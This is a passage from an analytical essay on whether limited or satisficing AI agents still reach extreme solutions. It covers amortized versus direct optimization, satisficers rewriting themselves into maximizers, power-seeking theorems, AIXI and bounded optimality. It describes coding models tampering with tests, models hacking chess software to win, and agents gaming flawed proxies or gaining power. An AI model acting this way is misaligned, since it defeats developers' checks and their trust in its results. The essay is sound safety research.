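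The critic then offered a counterexample from human life. Someone wants to save lives, and has only ever known living people with bodies. One day it occurs to them that a mind copied into a pleasant computer simulation would still count as alive, so helping people freeze their heads for later copying would save many lives. Evolution gave people their concern for each other, and in evolutionary terms this idea is bizarre, because the copies have no genes. The person's familiar experience didn't stop them from thinking of it. Similarly, the inventor Nikola Tesla had never seen a three-phase motor before he thought of one.

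By the end, the defender agreed that a smart agent could think of such plans, but still denied that it would want to carry them out unless its motivations were biased in a very specific way. This is a much weaker position than the claim that the plans would never come up.

The uploading example seems to favor the critic, at least for one kind of exploit. The person in it is asking what else would count as saving a life, not inspecting their own values for loopholes, and anyone who wants to do more of something might ask such a question. An agent that wanted more diamonds would likewise ask about easier ways to make them, and Liemonds would be a natural answer. If it couldn't tell Liemonds from diamonds, nothing would warn it. The blackboard scribbles are different, because no ordinary question about working hard leads to them. So the defender's argument is more convincing for exploits that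 look nothing like the real goal than for close imitations of it.

The defender also described a case where even a fairly hard search should stay among ordinary options. One program generates pictures of faces, and another scores how much a picture resembles a face. Some patterns of noise would get an extremely high score. But if the generator draws 10,000 pictures and someone keeps the five with the best scores, the defender expects five faces, because the generator almost never draws noise. The critic accepted this, provided the search applies fewer bits of optimization than it takes to make the generator produce an exploit, such as high-scoring noise. Choosing the best of 10,000 pictures applies about 13 bits.

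### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge gives a more general reason to expect familiar plans in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, published as part of his work at the AI safety company Conjecture. A *direct* optimizer searches for the best answer to each new problem, as a chess program does when it examines possible sequences of moves before each turn. An *amortized* optimizer learns from many solved problems how to go straight from a problem to an answer. Learning takes a lot of computation, but the system spreads it over all the answers it gives later, much as an accountant amortizes a cost by spreading it over time.

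For a problem *x* and a score *S*, the two work like this:

- Direct: the answer is the *y* with the highest *S*(*x*, *y*).
- Amortized: the answer is *f*(*x*), where *f* is the function that training found to fit past pairs of problems and solutions best.

The score may have helped to produce the past solutions, but the amortized system doesn't use it when answering. A reader of Conjecture's post pointed out that developers can use the same score in either way. They can have a language model write many answers and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest, which is direct optimization. Or they can train the model on the scores until its first answer is usually good, which is amortized optimization.

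Millidge argues that the amortized system would still differ from the direct one even if both had unlimited computing power. Suppose managers have always split the 100 hours somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40. The direct optimizer would find the split with the highest score, which is 100/0. The amortized system would learn exactly how often managers choose each split, so it would keep choosing splits between 40/60 and 60/40.

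Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The model has learned to predict text from today's internet, which contains people's guesses about what such a book might say but not the book itself, so a better model would only imitate those guesses better.

Millidge argues that more computing power makes a direct optimizer's behavior harder to predict, because its search can take it arbitrarily far from anything it did before. But more computing power might make an amortized system safer, provided that dangerous behavior is rare in its training data. The main remaining risk is that the system generalizes wrongly to cases unlike that data, though Millidge expects its behavior there to stay close to its past behavior.

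All of this depends on the training data. One reader of Conjecture's post objected that almost anything can be described as modeling a distribution, so the description isn't reassuring by itself. A system that learned from the recorded decisions of a ruthless planner would make ruthless plans without needing to search for them.

### How training can make an exploit familiar

Managers' past decisions are a fixed set of examples, but a system trained by reinforcement learning produces its own examples by trying things and learning from the rewards. Another reader of Conjecture's post noticed that extra computing power then mostly goes toward more attempts. If one of those attempts is an exploit that gets a high reward, it becomes an example for the system to copy. Developers could try to remove such examples, but that might be as hard as checking every option that a direct optimizer considers.

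A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model when its program passes a set of tests, one attempt in a million passes by tampering with the tests, and tampering always gets the highest score. In each round of training, the model makes ten attempts at every task and then learns to act like the best of the ten. If the probability of tampering is *p* before a round, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ afterwards, or about ten times larger when *p* is small.

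| Rounds of training | Probability of tampering on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 7 | 99.995% |

Each round supplies only about 3.3 bits of optimization, but training stores them, so after six rounds the model has about 20. It now does in one attempt what would have taken about a million attempts at the start. An observer who saw only the trained model would find that it barely searches, and the exploit would be a plan already familiar to the model.

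Real training is more complicated. The exploit has to come up at least once, which at these odds takes about a million attempts, or ten attempts at each of 100,000 tasks. Honest programs also pass many tests, so tampering has an advantage only on tasks the model can't solve honestly. But a model trained on millions of programs and discussions by programmers has probably been trained on accounts of people cheating on tests, so its initial probability of tampering is unlikely to be zero. Developers have also caught coding models tampering with their tests.

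Developers can penalize an exploit once they notice it, but the critic in the diamonds exchange doubted that this would be enough. Suppose an agent finds a new flaw in its value function every 100 steps of training, and its trainers take 50 steps to correct each one. Each correction removes the high score for that particular trick, but it may not weaken the general habit of trying odd tricks, which training reinforced for 50 steps and never punished. The defender thought that such a habit would get no reinforcement on balance and would lose influence to habits that keep earning rewards. The result probably depends on whether the penalty weakens the general habit or only the latest trick.

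Turner's argument doesn't rule out any of this. He criticizes agents that aim at high grades when they plan, and he explicitly sets aside the use of grades as rewards in training. On his own account, rewards shape the influences an agent ends up with. If the trainers accidentally reward the agent for cubic zirconia, a common imitation diamond, it will come to value something slightly different from diamonds. Similarly, a mother who wants her son to care about working hard, but rewards him by her own flawed judgment, could end up with a boy who likes to be near the gym teacher.

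### Adding search back

In Conjecture's post, Millidge considers a mostly amortized hybrid the most likely design for advanced AI, though he is very uncertain about it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a hybrid. It learned which moves looked promising and which positions looked strong, and used both to guide a search through possible continuations. People seem to be hybrids too. They do familiar tasks automatically, and plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

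A hybrid still gets its candidate plans from the learned part, so some of the protection remains. Millidge also argues that search may not go very far outside board games, because small errors in predicting the world grow quickly over a long plan, until the agent can predict almost nothing about where the plan will lead. Practical systems therefore plan a short way ahead, act, observe the result, and plan again. An agent like this would have trouble working out an elaborate scheme in advance, but it could still find an exploit by trial and error, particularly in programming, where it can rerun a test within seconds.

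Millidge thought that standard neural networks were badly suited to containing a powerful search, because each pass through the network takes a fixed number of steps. He noted that a language model can get around this limit by reading its own earlier output, which lets it continue a search from one pass to the next. He described asking a model to think step by step as a very basic form of planning. Since 2024, AI companies have used reinforcement learning to train models to do this at length. Such a model can try an approach, find that it fails, and try another before it answers, so his argument about network design applies less well to it.

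Reasoning at length also changes which ideas come up, because the model generates each new idea from a context that includes its failed attempts. Suppose one in every 1,000 ideas a model generates is to tamper with a test. The chance of at least one such idea in 100 is about 10%. If repeated failures raise the rate to one in 50, the chance over the next 100 ideas is about 87%.

Turner himself noticed that the range of actions available to an agent matters a lot. He discussed agents that choose each action by predicting how much an overseer would approve of it. He thought adversarial inputs would be manageable if the set of possible actions was small. But if the actions included three-paragraph descriptions, he expected that some would be seriously adversarial and that a smart agent would find them. Today's language models routinely write much more than three paragraphs.

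## The case that limited agents reach extreme solutions anyway

An agent with little time and a narrow range of ideas can still end up with an extreme plan. Defenders of the edge instantiation argument have described several ways this could happen. Each needs an extra assumption about the agent or its task, and critics usually dispute that assumption.

### The agent that wants to be surer

In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the agent flooded the workplace because its score kept rising with the amount of water. The obvious fix is to give the agent a goal it can complete. For example, it could score 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water would not raise the score.

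Yudkowsky argues that this agent might flood the workplace too. It can't be completely sure that the cauldron is full and will stay full, because a sensor might be faulty or somebody might tip the water out. If it is 99.9% sure, its expected score is 0.999. It could raise that to 0.9999 by building more agents to keep refilling the cauldron, and a maximizer prefers the higher score. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point in his book *Superintelligence* with an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips, and which can never be quite certain that it has.

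Even perfect certainty would add only 0.001 to the score, though. If examining another plan lowers the score by 0.005, as in the earlier search example, the agent should stop at 99.9%. If it lowers the score by only 0.00005, the agent can examine up to 18 plans to reach 99.99% without a net loss, and one more to reach 99.999%. After that, any further increase would be smaller than the loss from examining another plan.

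However, Yudkowsky's agent has no penalty for effort. People stop checking whether they locked the front door because they have other things to do, but an agent that wants only a full cauldron has no other use for its time and computing power. It may begin with something harmless, such as looking at the cauldron again, but it has no reason to stop there. So the argument is strongest for an agent with a single goal and no penalty for effort. Even a small penalty would make the agent stop, provided that it can't avoid the penalty by getting other machines to do the work.

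Making the goal more precise doesn't help. A commenter on AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) suggested an agent that wants exactly nine paperclips and loses points for any more. The reply was that the agent would take over the universe to build better and better ways of checking that there were nine.

### Plans that are good enough and also terrible

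A satisficer might take the first plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 and stop there, without trying to get closer to certainty. Yudkowsky answers that flooding the workplace also scores at least 0.999, so a satisficer has no reason to prefer four buckets of water to four thousand.

The agent would choose the flood more often if fewer harmless plans also met the standard. Suppose, as before, that ordinary plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that one plan in a million is extreme. The extreme plan meets any standard, and the agent looks at plans in random order.

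| Standard | Ordinary plans per million that pass | Chance that the agent takes the extreme plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.99999 | 10 | 9% |

The critics are right that an agent with a modest standard will almost certainly do something ordinary. A higher standard rules out ordinary plans and leaves the extreme one, so an ambitious satisficer is much less safe. Small risks also add up. An agent with a standard of 0.9 that made 100,000 separate choices of this kind would have about a 63% chance of taking an extreme plan at least once.

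Yudkowsky adds that the agent may not look at plans in random order. If just one stage of its thinking maximizes something, the agent can choose the extreme plan even if it satisfices at every other stage. His example is a stage that generates plans while using as little disk space as possible. Instructions to keep pouring water may well be shorter than instructions to pour, check the level and stop, so this stage could generate the flood plan first.

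This argument works only if extreme plans tend to score well on whatever the stage maximizes. A stage that put plans in alphabetical order would pick the flood no more often than chance. But engineers usually want software to be fast, cheap or short, and the fastest or cheapest way to do something often leaves out precautions. AI developers also add maximizing stages on purpose, such as best-of-*n* sampling.

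### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

A satisficer might also hand its task to something that isn't a satisficer. Armstrong imagines an agent that scores a point for each paperclip and accepts an expected score of nine, so it stops once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer in its place would expect at least as many paperclips, because it always takes the action with the highest expected score. If the agent can rewrite its own program, and making paperclips would otherwise take a complicated plan, then the easiest way to reach an expected score of nine is to become a maximizer. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers rule out every version of this strategy.

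One reader asked why an agent that already expected to meet its standard would change. Armstrong answered that an agent content to stay as it was would never get anything done, whereas becoming a maximizer is an action that meets the standard. His answer seems right only for an agent that hasn't yet found a plan. An agent that already knows how to make ten paperclips can make them. Another reader pointed out that if a satisficer considers ordinary plans first, it never gets as far as rewriting itself. A third reader cited a definition on which a satisficer takes into account the resources that optimizing uses, which gives it a reason not to become a maximizer.

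A commenter then gave a case where the agent has to change. Sally is a satisficer with a standard of nine expected paperclips, and she is about to go on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for the ten and so expect nine, which meets her standard, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the show.

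Sally has to do this because her standard is the best result the game allows. With a standard of 8.5, she could have left herself unchanged. She could also have chosen her whole strategy in advance, including refusing the nine, without rewriting anything. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that plans ahead would behave like a maximizer in many situations, which is true when the standard is this high.

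Part of the disagreement is about what satisfies the agent. If it wants an *expected* nine paperclips, it will accept a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of winning 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. If paperclips after the ninth add nothing to its score, it will reject the gamble and make nine. But Armstrong counts such an agent as a maximizer with a bounded score, and it has the same reason as the agent with the cauldron to keep raising its probability of success.

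The satisficer could also build a maximizer without changing its own program. Or, as one reader suggested, it could build a machine that copies itself and makes paperclips, which is far from a maximizer but still extremely dangerous. The machines would keep running after the satisficer had met its goal. Yudkowsky likewise sees no reason why a satisficer should build only satisficers.

Inventing a maximizer would be a roundabout way for most agents to get nine paperclips. But an agent that can already start copies of itself, or run an optimization program that somebody else wrote, may first think of handing over the task. A more hopeful reader expected satisficers to make modest demands, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition that might defeat them. That gives an agent a reason for restraint only as long as people could defeat it.

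Armstrong later described a design that doesn't turn directly into a maximizer. It tries to keep its expected score between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1, and its score is the one it picks. Picking at random gives an expected score of 0.5, and always picking the larger gives about 0.67. If the limits are just below and just above 0.5, maximizing would put the agent over the upper limit, but if they are just below and just above 0.67, it should maximize. The agent could also become a maximizer of a different score, worth 1 when the result lands between the limits and 0 otherwise, and then it would have a reason to keep making sure that the result lands there. Armstrong didn't claim that the design was directly useful for anything.

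### Counting the ways to survive Pac-Man

The table of standards assumed that only one plan in a million was extreme, which is disputable. A participant in an online discussion about satisficing defended the assumption by imagining developers who have an AI suggest a fixed number of plans and then pick at random from those that are good enough. The developers have penalized nearly every dangerous way of gaining power but forgotten about cornering the world's grain market. The participant saw no reason why most of the AI's plans would involve grain. Even if plans for gaining too much power were ten times as common as safe ones, filters that caught 90% of them would leave even odds of picking a safe plan.

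Another participant answered that satisficers tend to seek power, a result from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player around a maze. The player can go left and die at once, or go right, survive, and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have scores of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments. A maximizer takes the outcome with the highest score. A satisficer with a standard of 3 picks at random among the outcomes that score at least 3.

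| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies | 50% |

The maximizer survives under four of the six assignments. The satisficer is always at least as likely to survive as to die, and it is certain to survive under two assignments.

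The theorem generalizes this. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if, whenever it leads to the smaller group of outcomes (here, death), swapping some of the outcomes' scores would make it lead to the larger group (the cherry and the apple). If *n* swaps always do this, and no two cases lead to the same swapped scores, then at least *n* times as many assignments of scores favor the larger group as favor the smaller. Surviving usually leaves more outcomes open than dying, so most assignments favor surviving. The result covers maximizers, satisficers, agents that try to get the lowest score, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, so an agent doesn't avoid the tendency just by searching less.

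But averaged over the six assignments, the maximizer and the satisficer both survive two-thirds of the time, and so would an agent that ignored the scores and picked one of the three outcomes at random, because two of the three outcomes require surviving. The version for agents that draw a few options also assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be drawn. Critics who think that a trained agent considers only familiar plans reject this assumption.

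Turner and Tadepalli agree that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that can't find the larger group of outcomes. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for AI. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that explores better will leave if the rewards are elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them to many different outcomes. If so, some of the narrowness that critics rely on is a lack of skill that developers are working to fix.

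Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this type don't show that AI systems will seize power. He focuses on an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents that choose optimally, but expects many of his points to apply to its successors. An agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do if those values were shuffled doesn't affect its choices. Shuffled values matter only if training could easily have produced them, and showing that requires a separate argument about designers and training.

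*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the critique, gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these four acts would give the highest value to something other than helping. That is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her.

The count also depends on how one divides the outcomes. Thorstad replaces the single outcome of being shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most assignments of values favor entering it. If AI systems would enter, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to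 what an agent will do.

Thorstad seems to be right that the theorem can't predict the behavior of a particular agent. The theorem is more useful when designers have very little control over the goals that training produces, because counting possible goals may then be the best basis for a guess. Even so, any Pac-Man player would try to stay alive, whereas edge instantiation is about agents that go to extremes. Thorstad remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

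### Whether hard tasks need a dangerous search

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalized conversation between its author and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, starts from the task rather than the agent. Almost every possible plan for curing cancer, for example, would fail. Wentworth's character claims that most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and that most of those do it in ways that are bad for people. Human values are complicated, so a plan that ignores them is unlikely to respect them by luck.

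This claim is about the list of possible plans before anyone has chosen one, so it would apply equally to a program that only suggests plans and leaves the decision to people. Those people would have to recognize the harmful suggestions and might have to read a huge number of suggestions before finding a good one.

The harder the task, the more likely a search is to find a fake solution before a real one. Suppose one plan in a million only looks as if it works. On an easy task, where one plan in 100 really works, a search finds 10,000 real solutions for every fake. On a hard task, where one plan in a billion works, it finds 1,000 fakes for every real solution. An agent that stops at the first apparent success on the hard task will almost always stop at a fake, so stopping early doesn't protect it. I think this is the most serious problem for the bounded-search objection, because the agent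 fails even though it searches no further than its task requires.

The conclusion depends on fake solutions or harmful plans being common compared with real solutions, and this varies from task to task. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the point by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, from beating a chess grandmaster and proving the Riemann hypothesis to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

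Several readers answered that chess programs are harmless because their designers let them consider only legal moves. A general system looking for the most likely way to win has more options. One reader imagined it advising a player to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, so that the grandmaster would realize someone knew about his affair and lose on purpose.

Ngo agreed that a sufficiently powerful system would do undesirable things when given almost any task, but he was asking about the first system able to do a particular useful task. Evolution made humans good at acting in the world and not especially good at abstract thinking, so a machine might surpass people at science while remaining much worse than them at taking power. Other readers suggested that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how much it involves the outside world. Proving a theorem involves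 very little of the outside world, while running a company involves dealing with customers and competitors. This rule seems sensible, but nobody in the discussion could say exactly where curing cancer would fall under it.

Readers also disagreed about how much the rarity of good plans matters. One argued that if people can tell good plans from bad ones, they can train a system to find good ones even if these are very rare. Going from one good plan in 100 to one in ten billion only raises the number of bits needed to pick out a good plan from about 7 to about 33. Another replied that if each plan takes ten hours to judge and one in 100 million is good, finding a good one would take about 100,000 years.

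The first reader answered that trainers don't have to wait for a success. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one, so the robot could learn from failed attempts. He thought a hard task might need between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. Nobody could get 1,000 bits by sampling and keeping the best, since that would take more than 10³⁰⁰ samples. Most of the bits would have to come from training, which can also make fakes familiar, as in the test-tampering example.

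Another reader doubted that a long, difficult search has to serve a fixed goal. Someone who spends five minutes cleaning a kitchen acts much like a clean-kitchen maximizer, but someone who spends months looking for a job often changes their mind about what they want. If AI systems also revised their goals in response to people, they could search hard without maximizing any one score. Whether they do depends on how developers train them, and a system that spent months optimizing one fixed score would not have this protection.

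### What good behavior under a narrow search shows

Even if a system behaves well today, a later version may consider plans that the present one can't find. Yudkowsky calls this the *context change* problem. A system that has learned to value human smiles may at first have no way to produce them except by making people happy, so its developers would see the behavior they wanted. Once the system was able to make microscopic smiley faces, it would make those instead, although its goal had not changed.

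Suppose there are two systems. One has a proxy with no errors, and the other's proxy gives a very high score to one bad plan in every million. Each considers ten plans per task. Over 1,000 tasks, the flawed system considers 10,000 plans, so it has only about a 1% chance of finding a bad one. If developers begin with even odds that their system is the flawed one, a perfect record lowers that probability only from 50% to about 49.75%. If a later version considers a million plans per task, the flawed system has about a 63% chance of finding a bad plan on each task.

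The test record is much better evidence about common errors than about rare ones. If one plan in 1,000 were bad, the flawed system would almost certainly have chosen one during the same tests. Yudkowsky worries that developers will fix the common errors, see the problems stop, and conclude that they know how to handle all errors of this kind.

Simple AI systems have already changed their behavior in new surroundings. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many, and in new environments it cut down every tree. Neither agent searched more widely than before, so these examples show the effect of a new situation rather than of wider search.

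Thorstad doesn't think such failures will grow into catastrophes. He expects errors to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations, and points out that many of the examples come from very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research, it refused.

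This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan when someone described it. But Thorstad's question stated the harm openly, and a system searching on its own may find a plan whose harm is much harder to see. A better test would give the system the task, let it search far more widely than it will in ordinary use, and check which plans it chooses.

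## Where limited search ends and idealized optimization begins

Both sides accept that no real agent compares every option, so the dispute is about how far short of that ideal an agent must fall before extreme solutions stop being a worry. The earlier calculations about stopping measured this by the number of options the agent examines, because they treated each one as a fresh draw from the same pool. Many searches don't work that way, and for those the number is a poor measure.

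### Blind and guided search

Suppose a plan consists of 100 settings, each a number between 0 and 1, and its score is their sum. The highest possible score is 100, reached when every setting is at its upper limit. Random plans mostly score close to 50, because their high and low settings tend to cancel out. The best of 1,000 random plans scores about 59, and the best of a million about 64. Fewer than one random plan in 10⁵⁷ scores above 90, so no computer could get near that extreme by sampling plans at random.

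Another agent starts with one random plan. It pushes each setting to its limit in turn and keeps the change if the score rises. After 100 tries it has reached the corner. If it doesn't know which way to push, it can pick a setting at random, give it a new random value, and keep only the improvements. It still does far better than the agent that draws whole plans.

| Method | Tries | Typical score |
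|---|---|---|
| Draw whole plans at random, keep the best | 1,000 | 59 |
| Draw whole plans at random, keep the best | 1,000,000 | 64 |
| Redraw one setting at random, keep improvements | 100 | 63 |
| Redraw one setting at random, keep improvements | 1,000 | 91 |
| Push each setting to its limit in turn | 100 | 100 |

The first method is a blind search, in which each try is independent of earlier ones. The others are guided searches, which start each try from the best plan so far, so small gains add up.

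This also changes when a rational agent should stop. If each try lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01, then by the reservation rule the blind agent should take the first plan that scores above about 56.7, which takes 98 tries on average. The agent that pushes settings to their limits gains about half a point per try, fifty times what it loses by trying, so it should continue to the corner. Both agents stop when they should, after about 100 tries, but the first ends up with a fairly ordinary plan and the second with the most extreme plan possible.

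Guided search can reach an extreme through small, familiar steps, as with the agent that moved one hour at a time between its two tasks, but only if the score rises along the way. If a plan scored 1 for being within a point of the corner and 0 otherwise, the agent could only guess. Yudkowsky's two main examples differ in this respect. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a fifth bucket of water scores slightly more than a fourth, and the agent can continue from there to a flood. It is less obvious that small steps lead from making people happy to making microscopic smiley faces. An agent that stopped cheering people up to build its first tiny-face machine would probably lose smiles for a while, so a simple guided search would reject that step. A limited agent therefore seems much more likely to flood the workplace than to discover microscopic faces.

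### The ideal agent and the best program for a machine

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an exact definition of the ideal that both sides have in mind, an agent called AIXI. It assumes only that some computer program could describe its environment. It considers every such environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each possible action, it calculates the total reward it can expect, averaged over these environments, if it keeps choosing as well as possible afterwards. It takes the action with the highest total.

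No computer can run AIXI, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that finite computation can't even approximate it. One reason is that it is very hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that accepts an action slightly worse than the best avoids this difficulty. By also revising the definition of value over an endless future, Leike and Hutter obtained a version that a computer can approach by running for longer and longer. But nobody can tell how long is long enough, so at any given moment the computer's answer might still be far off.

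Hutter also described a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length *l* and gives each a limited time *t*. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that the aim is an agent at least as intelligent as any program that uses no more than a set amount of time per step. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), AIXItl needs a computation time of *t* × 2ˡ, which is hopeless in practice. For programs of up to 300 bits, or about 37 typed characters, 2ˡ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

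Even a simplified version of the ideal agent needs an infeasible amount of computation, but this supports the critics less than it seems to. The factor of 2ˡ comes from checking every program to guarantee that none is better. A guided search avoids this factor but loses the guarantee.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more realistic standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A perfectly rational agent behaves in whatever way has the highest expected value *V* in its environment **E**, whether or not any machine could behave like that:

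*f*ₒₚₜ = argmax over all ways of behaving *f* of *V*(*f*, **E**)

A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program *l* among those that its machine *M* can run:

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax over all programs *l* for *M* of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. For a computer with eight megabytes of memory, the bounded-optimal chess program is whichever of the roughly 2 to the power of 67 million programs that fit gets the best results under tournament conditions. At least one such program must exist, although nobody knows what it is.

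Real systems fall short of this standard too, but it is possible to meet. Meeting it isn't necessarily safe, because the definition still contains an argmax, now over programs instead of actions. If designers measure *V* with a flawed proxy, the best program is the one that scores highest on the proxy, and it will use the proxy's flaws wherever that raises its score. The program doesn't have to do any searching itself. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the agent doesn't even need to contain a representation of its score. The coding model described earlier, which had learned to tamper with tests, is an example.

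Whether a machine's limits protect against an exploit depends on how long the exploit takes to run. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a fixed deadline for each decision, the best simple program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. In their example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the machine should use the one rated 0.5. If there were also an exploit that the proxy rated at 0.9 and that took 9 seconds, the machine wouldn't use it, and its owners might think their proxy was sound until they bought a faster computer. If the exploit took one second, the best program would use it under any deadline long enough for the original procedures.

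### Hard problems with easy exploits

Computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives the critics another argument. Exact planning is intractable in general. Leike and Hutter list several results for agents that can't observe everything relevant about their situation. Computer scientists expect no fast general method even for deciding whether such an agent has a plan that beats a given standard, and if the plan's length is unlimited, no algorithm can decide every case. Leike and Hutter also prove that in the very general environments AIXI considers, no algorithm can always find even a nearly optimal plan.

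These results are about guarantees that cover every case, and an agent can often do well without one. A driver who has to visit 50 towns has about 3 × 10⁶² possible routes, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest. But if the driver can go straight from any town to any other, a fast method finds a route at most twice as long as the shortest. The driver works out the shortest network of roads that connects all the towns, follows it around, and skips any town already visited. Some problems have no fast approximation like this, and the complexity argument is stronger for them.

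More importantly, an agent can choose an extreme solution without finding the best one. Suppose the score for the 100 settings also includes a bonus of 0 to 5 points that depends in a complicated way on how all the settings fit together. Finding the exact maximum could then be infeasible for any computer. But pushing every setting to its limit is as easy as before and still scores at least 100, while no plan can score more than 105.

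An exploit can also be easier to find than an honest solution. No computer can play chess perfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told AI models to beat a strong chess program. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win by legal moves, they often exploited flaws in the game's software.

Other exploits are harder to find. If an exploit requires setting 100 switches to exactly the right positions, and a wrong arrangement gives no hint about the right one, finding it could take about 10³⁰ tries. Passwords are secure for the same reason. Complexity can hide an exploit this well only if partial progress toward it earns no reward.

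### Planning further ahead in an unpredictable world

Critics can reply that guided search is easy in an example with 100 settings because every try gets an immediate and accurate score. Real-world decisions may take years to produce results, which may depend on what thousands of other people do. Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that, for this reason, superior information processing brings diminishing returns as plans get longer.

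Barak and Edelman's main comparison is with weather forecasting. For days or weeks ahead, detailed models that need a lot of computing power beat simple ones. Further ahead, their advantage shrinks until they are no better than a simple rule. Barak and Edelman expect the same of elaborate strategies for companies or countries. They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2, although the chief executives earned three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. The test scores are only suggestive, since companies choose their leaders for many other qualities, and small differences among people may not show what a much larger difference would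 do.

Their argument about training bears more directly on guided search. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The agent gets through 20 steps about 36% of the time, but through 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time. The longer the task, the more rarely the agent gets any signal to learn from, until it is like someone guessing a password. An agent running a company also can't go back to an earlier position and try another move, as a chess program can.

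Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks with results that are easy to grade. In their example, an AI that writes software and the tests for its future work could write a faulty test, getting a low score once and high scores from then on. They argue that it would have no reason to do this if its training rewarded each task separately. Similarly, GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word, doesn't make its first predictions worse to make later ones better. It could make its own text very predictable by writing "blah" over and over, since after about ten repetitions the next one is almost certain, but the first few would be bad predictions.

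One reader pointed out that an AI would need only a single elaborate strategy that worked, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none would. Another thought they had reversed which professions plan for the long term. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had a long-term program for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman eventually turned into a proof, while many companies plan only for the next quarter. A third objected that training on short tasks could still produce a system with a long-term goal. Such a system would have a reason to score well on every task, to keep further training from changing its goal.

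A footnote in the essay matters more for edge instantiation than any of these. Barak and Edelman grant that an AI trained on short-term tests, such as tests of a bridge design, might still optimize the score too far. They think regularization, which penalizes a model for complicated or unusual solutions, can probably deal with this. But many exploits, such as tampering with a test, are simple, so the penalty may not prevent them. Unpredictability makes it hard to plan a world takeover years in advance, the scenario they were criticizing. It is less of an obstacle to a long process with feedback along the way, such as a company raising its revenue slightly every week by cutting back on something its targets leave out.

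### Quantilizers

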